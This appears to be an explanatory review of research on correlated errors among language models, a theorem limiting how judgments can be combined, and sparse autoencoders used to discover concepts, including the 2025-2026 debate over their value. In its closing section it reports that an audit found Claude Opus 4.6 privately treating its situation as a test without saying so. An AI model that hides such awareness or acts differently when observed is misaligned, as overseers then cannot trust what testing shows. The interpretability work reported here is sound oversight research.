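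Chen tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 competition mathematics problems and found 17 that every model failed. No method of choosing among the models' answers can solve those 17. They make up 5.2% of the problems, about twice the share that the pairwise correlations predicted, though 17 problems are too few for a precise estimate.

How much a majority vote among models helps depends on the subject. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Agreement was more informative in *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), where four models from different families were unanimously wrong on none of 530 mathematics problems and on 6 of 198 difficult science questions. On one of those six, all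 four gave an energy per mole, while the answer key gave the same quantity per gram.

Kim and colleagues want leaderboards to continuously track how correlated models' errors are. This would need no new tests, because leaderboards already collect many models' answers to the same questions, and it could help developers choose models that work well together. Chen's results suggest that leaderboards should also publish how often all models fail on the same question. Kim's team also notes that laws such as New York City's Local Law 144 require audits of hiring algorithms, but that few studies examine what happens when several firms use the same algorithm.

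### A limit on combining judgments

In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) ask whether there is a safe general rule for combining judgments. In their setup, two or more agents, human or machine, each estimate the probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. Their estimates are calibrated, meaning that the answer is yes in 70% of the cases where an agent's estimate is 70%. An agent deciding alone would say yes whenever its estimate is above 50%.

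A collaboration strategy is a fixed rule that turns the agents' estimates p₁, …, pₙ into one yes or no. Averaging them is one such rule, and following the most confident agent is another. The theorem uses two definitions:

- A strategy is *reliable* if, in every possible setting with calibrated agents, it is at least as accurate as the least accurate agent.
- A strategy is *non-collaborative* if there is one agent whose decision it always follows when all the estimates lie strictly between 0 and 1. If that agent's estimate is exactly one half, the strategy must always give the same answer.

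The theorem is that every reliable strategy is non-collaborative, so any rule that really combines agents' judgments will do worse than every agent alone in at least one setting.

The method of their proof yields a small example. Two doctors estimate the chance that each of 18 patients is ill, and a clinic averages the two estimates:

| Patients | Truth | Doctor A | Doctor B | Average | Who is wrong |
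|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Ill | 75% | 100% | 88% | Nobody |
| 2 | Healthy | 75% | 33% | 54% | A and the average |
| 1 | Ill | 100% | 33% | 67% | B |
| 6 | Ill | 100% | 75% | 88% | Nobody |
| 2 | Healthy | 33% | 75% | 54% | B and the average |
| 1 | Ill | 33% | 100% | 67% | A |

Both doctors are calibrated (taking 33% as one third). Doctor A, for example, gives 75% to eight patients, of whom six are ill. Each doctor makes three mistakes, but averaging their estimates gives four, because the average classifies every patient as ill. In this example, a doctor's 75% is never right when the other doctor's estimate is 33%. Calibration doesn't reveal this, because it only measures how often the 75% is right overall.

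Someone with records of both doctors' estimates and the outcomes could learn that pattern and classify all 18 patients correctly. Peng and colleagues conclude that successful collaboration needs either such joint data or independent judgments, and the shared errors of language models make independence hard to assume. The theorem also allows one safe form of teamwork, in which one agent decides and another overrules it only when completely certain. If doctor A decides and doctor B overrules only when B's estimate is 100%, they make two mistakes.

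The theorem does not show how often a sensible rule will fail in practice. It covers only yes-or-no decisions scored by the number of mistakes. If probabilities are scored by squared error instead, their average is never worse than the worst agent.

Variety can be useful for a different reason when people choose from a list. *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* (Peng, Raghavan and colleagues, 2023) models someone who wants a romance 70% of the time and an action film 30% of the time. Because this person will watch just one film, the best long list under the model's assumptions is about 70% romance and 30% action, even though a list of only romances has the highest total expected value.

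## Can sparse autoencoders find patterns that nobody thought to look for?

Researchers with a large collection of texts often don't know what to measure. They may know which headlines attracted the most clicks, for example, but not what those headlines have in common. Since 2025, Peng and several of the same co-authors have used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to answer such questions.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

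A text embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, which makes embeddings useful for prediction. But each number usually reflects many concepts, so people can't tell what the number means.

An SAE rewrites the embedding as a list of features, only a few of which are active (not zero), and then rebuilds the embedding from them. In the version that Peng and others use, the two steps are:

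- z = ReLU(TopK(W(e − b) + c))
- ê = Vz + b

Here e is the original embedding, z is the list of features and ê is the rebuilt embedding. The matrix W produces one score for each feature. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU sets any remaining negative scores to zero. The matrix V then turns the features back into an embedding. Training adjusts W, V, b and c to minimize the squared difference between e and ê.

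Researchers don't give the network a list of concepts. A dataset may involve thousands of concepts, but a single headline involves only a few. The network can therefore rebuild a headline well from a few active features if each one represents a specific concept, such as cats or climate change. Adding more features usually makes each one more specific. On restaurant reviews, a network with 16 features might have one for price, while a network with 32 might have separate ones for high and low prices.

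### From headlines to hypotheses

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method called HypotheSAEs. Rajiv Movva and Peng were equal first authors, and Nikhil Garg, Jon Kleinberg and Pierson were co-authors. The method takes a set of texts, each with an outcome, and produces a list of plain-language concepts that predict the outcome.

One of their datasets came from Upworthy, a website that tested headlines by randomly showing visitors different ones for the same article. The team took the most and least clicked headlines from each test and looked for concepts that predicted which of the two got more clicks.

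They first trained two SAEs on embeddings of the headlines, without any information about clicks. One had 256 features, with 8 active for each headline, and the other had 32, with 4 active.

They then selected the features that best predicted the winner, using a regression that gives each feature a weight, β. The regression minimises its prediction error plus a penalty, λ(|β₁| + |β₂| + …). Because every nonzero weight adds to the penalty, the regression sets most weights to exactly zero. The team adjusted λ until 20 features remained.

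Finally, an LLM, GPT-4o, named each feature. It read ten headlines that activated the feature strongly and ten that activated it weakly, and proposed a concept that only the strong examples shared. For one feature, the strong examples included a headline about a dog rescue that ended in "a big surprise" and another about a girl who "stunned" people. GPT-4o named this feature "mentions being surprised or shocked".

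GPT-4o proposed three names for each feature. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, then checked each name by marking which of 200 headlines fitted it. Half of the headlines activated the feature strongly and half weakly. The team kept the name that matched the feature best.

### How much a name can lose

The regression selects features, but the final hypotheses are about the concepts that name them. Movva and colleagues proved a "triangle inequality" that limits how much predictive power can change between the two. Let Z be 1 when a feature is active and Ẑ be 1 when a text contains the concept. Let S be the size of the gap in average outcome between texts where the variable is 1 and texts where it is 0. If outcomes lie between 0 and 1, then:

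|S(Ẑ) − S(Z)| ≤ (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(Pr[Ẑ = 0], Pr[Z = 0])

Precision is the share of texts containing the concept that activate the feature, and recall is the share of texts activating the feature that contain the concept. The denominator is usually close to 1 because any given concept is absent from most texts.

Suppose precision and recall are both 0.84, and the feature and the concept are each absent from 95% of texts. The gap can then shrink by up to 0.16 / 0.95, or about 0.17. The 15 headline concepts that passed the team's final test had gaps between 0.09 and 0.26, and only one was larger than 0.17. For the other 14, the whole effect could disappear when a name replaces the feature, and the inequality would still hold.

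Even the team's average F1 score of 0.84, which combines precision and recall to measure how well names match features, may be too high, because they measured it on strongly and weakly activating texts rather than whole datasets. The inequality is therefore more a reason to use the method than a guarantee of its results.

An experiment on Yelp restaurant reviews gives more direct support. The team generated ten names for each of 20 features and compared the name that best matched the feature with the one that matched it worst. The best name predicted ratings more accurately for 17 of the 20 features. For one feature, the best name, about disputes over billing or refunds, predicted ratings, while the worst, about restaurants responding to complaints in general, did not.

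### What the tests found

Movva and colleagues compared HypotheSAEs with three other methods. BERTopic groups similar texts into topics. NLParam trains a small network to predict the outcome and uses an LLM to name its parts. HypoGeniC prompts an LLM with labelled examples to generate hypotheses directly. Each method produced 20 hypotheses for each of three datasets: the headlines, the Yelp reviews, and speeches from the US Congress of 2005 to 2007, where the outcome was the speaker's party. The table shows how many hypotheses were statistically significant when the team tested each set of 20 together on texts that had not been used to generate them.

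| Method | Headlines | Yelp | Congress | Total out of 60 | Cost on Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 | $1.29 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 | $69.92 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 | $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 | $11.02 |

NLParam and HypoGeniC cost more, even though the team gave them only 20,000 of the 114,000 speech excerpts, because they use an LLM to read every training example. HypotheSAEs needs an LLM only to name the selected features and check the names.

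To find out how much the SAE contributed, the team removed it and kept the other steps. The best version without an SAE took features directly from the embeddings and produced 30 significant hypotheses out of 60, well short of 45 but more than any of the other methods. Part of the advantage therefore comes from the way HypotheSAEs selects and names features.

The team also compared how well each full set of hypotheses predicted the outcome. HypotheSAEs predicted better in eight of the nine comparisons. The exception was against HypoGeniC on Yelp, where HypotheSAEs explained 75.5% of the variation in ratings and HypoGeniC explained 77.5%. HypoGeniC's strongest Yelp hypotheses nearly restated the rating, such as "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience". HypotheSAEs found more specific complaints, including food poisoning and dishonest business practices. But several of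 its 15 significant Yelp hypotheses were about rude staff, so it found fewer than 15 different patterns.

The method also added to the findings of a well-known earlier study of the same speeches, which had listed 300 phrases typical of one party or the other. In a larger run of 100 hypotheses, 33 were significant, and 28 of those still predicted party after the team accounted for the phrases. The method's concepts can also be easier to interpret than the phrases. The earlier study linked the phrase "oil companies" to Democrats but didn't show what they thought of the companies. The matching hypothesis was that the speaker criticises oil companies or their practices.

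These results depend on how accurately GPT-4o-mini, an LLM, identified which of the unseen texts contained each concept. If it applied a concept too broadly, a significant result might not hold for the concept as people understand it. Three outside researchers rated 24 of the 30 significant hypotheses about headlines and speeches as helpful and 29 as clear, but they did not check how GPT-4o-mini had applied them.

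The hypotheses also describe correlations and don't establish causes. Speeches with the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" were more likely to come from Republicans, probably because Republicans controlled the Senate at the time and handled more of its procedural business. Upworthy's randomized tests can show that one headline caused more clicks than another, but they don't isolate the effect of surprise, because the two headlines may differ in many ways.

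### Known and unknown concepts

HypotheSAEs appeared just as other researchers were losing confidence in SAEs. Much of the early excitement was about using them to understand and control language models. Anthropic had found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models and strengthened it to make a chatbot that brought the bridge into every response. But two large evaluations in 2025 found that simpler methods worked better.

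Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested concept detection on 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used SAE features did no better overall than classifiers that used the language model's original internal numbers. This held even when training data was scarce or some labels were wrong, where SAEs might have helped.

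*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detection on 500 concepts, and four simpler methods beat the SAE. It also tested steering, which means making a model include a chosen concept in its answers. Asking for the concept in the prompt and further training on examples both worked better than strengthening an SAE feature. After the 2025 results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give SAE research a lower priority.

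Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that these failures share a cause. Peng and Movva were again equal first authors, with the same three co-authors as before. In detection and steering, the researcher names the concept at the start, whereas hypothesis generation is a search for the concept. The team argues that SAEs are especially useful for hypothesis generation, even if other methods are better at detection and steering. An "unknown" concept can be a familiar one. For example, a researcher may not know that surprise predicts clicks.

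The team suggests several reasons for this pattern. An SAE is at a disadvantage in detection because it does not rebuild its input perfectly, so its features contain less information than the original representation. Prompting is good at steering because developers train language models to follow instructions. But an SAE lists all the concepts in a large dataset, often as precise features, so that a researcher can search for the relevant ones. Neither a prompt nor an ordinary classifier can easily do this.

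The precision matters in one of the team's main examples, a study by Anthropic researchers of how a model writes rhyming couplets. After the model finished a line ending in "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" was active before the model wrote the next line, which ended with that word. Further experiments confirmed that the model had planned the rhyme. A feature for animals in general would have left it unclear whether the model was planning a rhyme.

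Researchers can also check a discovered concept afterwards. If a feature misses some headlines about surprise, a detector that relies on it will make mistakes. In hypothesis generation, the feature only has to suggest the idea, and researchers can then test on new headlines whether surprise predicts clicks. After naming a concept, HypotheSAEs uses an LLM instead of the SAE to identify which texts contain it.

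The team sees uses for this in AI auditing and other sciences. Auditors could look for unexpected details that influence a model's hiring recommendations, as well as testing the effects of race and gender. Medical researchers could search patient notes for symptoms that predict an outcome, or check whether an accurate model relies on information it should not use, a problem the REFORMS checklist also covers.

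### A softer second version

The 2025 version of the position paper was titled *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. Its conclusion classified the successful uses of sparse autoencoders as discovery and the unsuccessful ones as work with known concepts. The version for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, is titled *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, which omits the advice against using them to act on known concepts.

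The later version also says that SAEs may have potential for known concepts, and cites increasingly positive results, especially when cost matters. The main claim about discovery did not change, but the negative results became a reason to expect less of SAEs on known concepts rather than to avoid them.

Newer evidence supports the change. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) revisited the AxBench steering test, using labelled examples to choose and name the SAE features. Steering then performed nearly as well as LoRA, a way of training a model further that takes little compute. Some of the earlier failure therefore came from how researchers chose features. But this result does not make SAEs the best choice for steering, since the method needed labelled examples to come close to LoRA, which already existed.

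### Is discovery enough?

A more basic objection is that many important problems involve known concepts. A developer who wants to detect deception, or remove a model's knowledge of biological weapons, already knows what to look for. In an online exchange that Samuel Marks of Anthropic reposted, a researcher defending DeepMind's negative results wrote that early hopes for SAEs had been much broader, and had included representing concepts crisply and, ideally, breaking a model down completely into its parts. The researcher wrote that finding unknown unknowns "remains promising but is a weaker claim alone". Marks disagreed that the detection tests were a good measure of how crisply SAEs represent concepts.

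The applications that Peng and colleagues list offer a partial answer. An auditor may know that a hiring model could be biased without knowing which details of a résumé affect its decisions. Once an SAE has revealed a concept, researchers can use simpler methods to detect it. Discovering concepts this way makes SAEs useful in more situations, but it doesn't help a developer who already knows which concept to look for and needs a reliable detector.

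Others have used SAEs for discovery in several fields. In *BehaviorBox*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) trained one on word embeddings combined with the probabilities that language models gave to each word, to find small differences between models. They found, for example, that a larger model predicted archaic spellings in historical texts, such as "wood" for "would", better than a smaller one from the same family. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) applies the approach to economics, using SAEs already trained on other texts to supply many concepts that researchers can test together. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Stevens, Beattie and colleagues (2025) apply SAEs to images.

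### Would another SAE find the same patterns?

The concepts an SAE finds may depend partly on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. SAEs with about 131,000 features each shared only 30% of them. TopK SAEs, the kind used in HypotheSAEs, varied more than an older design. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives one useful way to break down a model's representations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

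One SAE may miss concepts that another finds, but this matters less for discovery than for a full explanation of a model. If surprise predicts clicks on new headlines, that finding holds even if another SAE would have missed it. But checking can only remove false discoveries, not reveal the concepts an SAE missed, so an auditor who finds nothing hasn't proved that a model has no hidden bias.

In October 2026, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argued that SAE features are more stable than they had seemed. They start from the assumption that a text's representation, f(x), is a sum of basic parts:

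f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

Each a is a fixed direction that stands for one concept, and each z measures how strongly that concept is present in the text. Only a few z values are above zero for any one text. They prove that, under further mathematical conditions, these "atomic" features are unique and larger SAEs recover more of them, starting with the most common.

They explain the idea using the example of a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. With a tiny vocabulary, the person might invent one word for the pair, "sidewalktree". But that word is awkward when a tree stands alone, so separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" become more efficient. Similarly, an SAE that must describe varied texts with a few features should tend towards the same basic concepts, even if its training data is different.

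Peng, Kleinberg and Garg tested this on two embedding models, using sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the features in SAEs of roughly 4,000 had a match in every larger size. SAEs trained on different types of data shared 26% to 59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, an older way of summarising data. As the SAEs grew, narrower features replaced some broad ones, but the broad ones returned in even larger SAEs, as the theory predicts.

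This is encouraging for HypotheSAEs, which also uses embeddings and whose largest SAE had 4,096 features. It does not contradict Paulo and Belrose, who compared much larger SAEs trained on the inner layers of language models, where many features may stand for rarer concepts. The theory also requires a suitable number of active features, k, which researchers don't know in advance. The tests agree with the theory's predictions but do not prove that atomic features exist.

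### The debate in late 2026

Leading AI companies have moved away from the original goal of breaking a model down completely. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the DeepMind team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems. In 2026, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* announced a similar change at Anthropic, towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only a model's output may miss a problem.

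This makes discovery more important, but SAEs now have competition. In May 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, introduced a method that doesn't use a list of features. One language model describes another model's internal activity in ordinary words, and a third tries to rebuild the activity from that description. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test but did not mention this in its output. Training rewards descriptions that allow accurate rebuilding, but these can still be false, so the team checked its findings with other methods. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* still called SAEs a valuable tool in June 2026.
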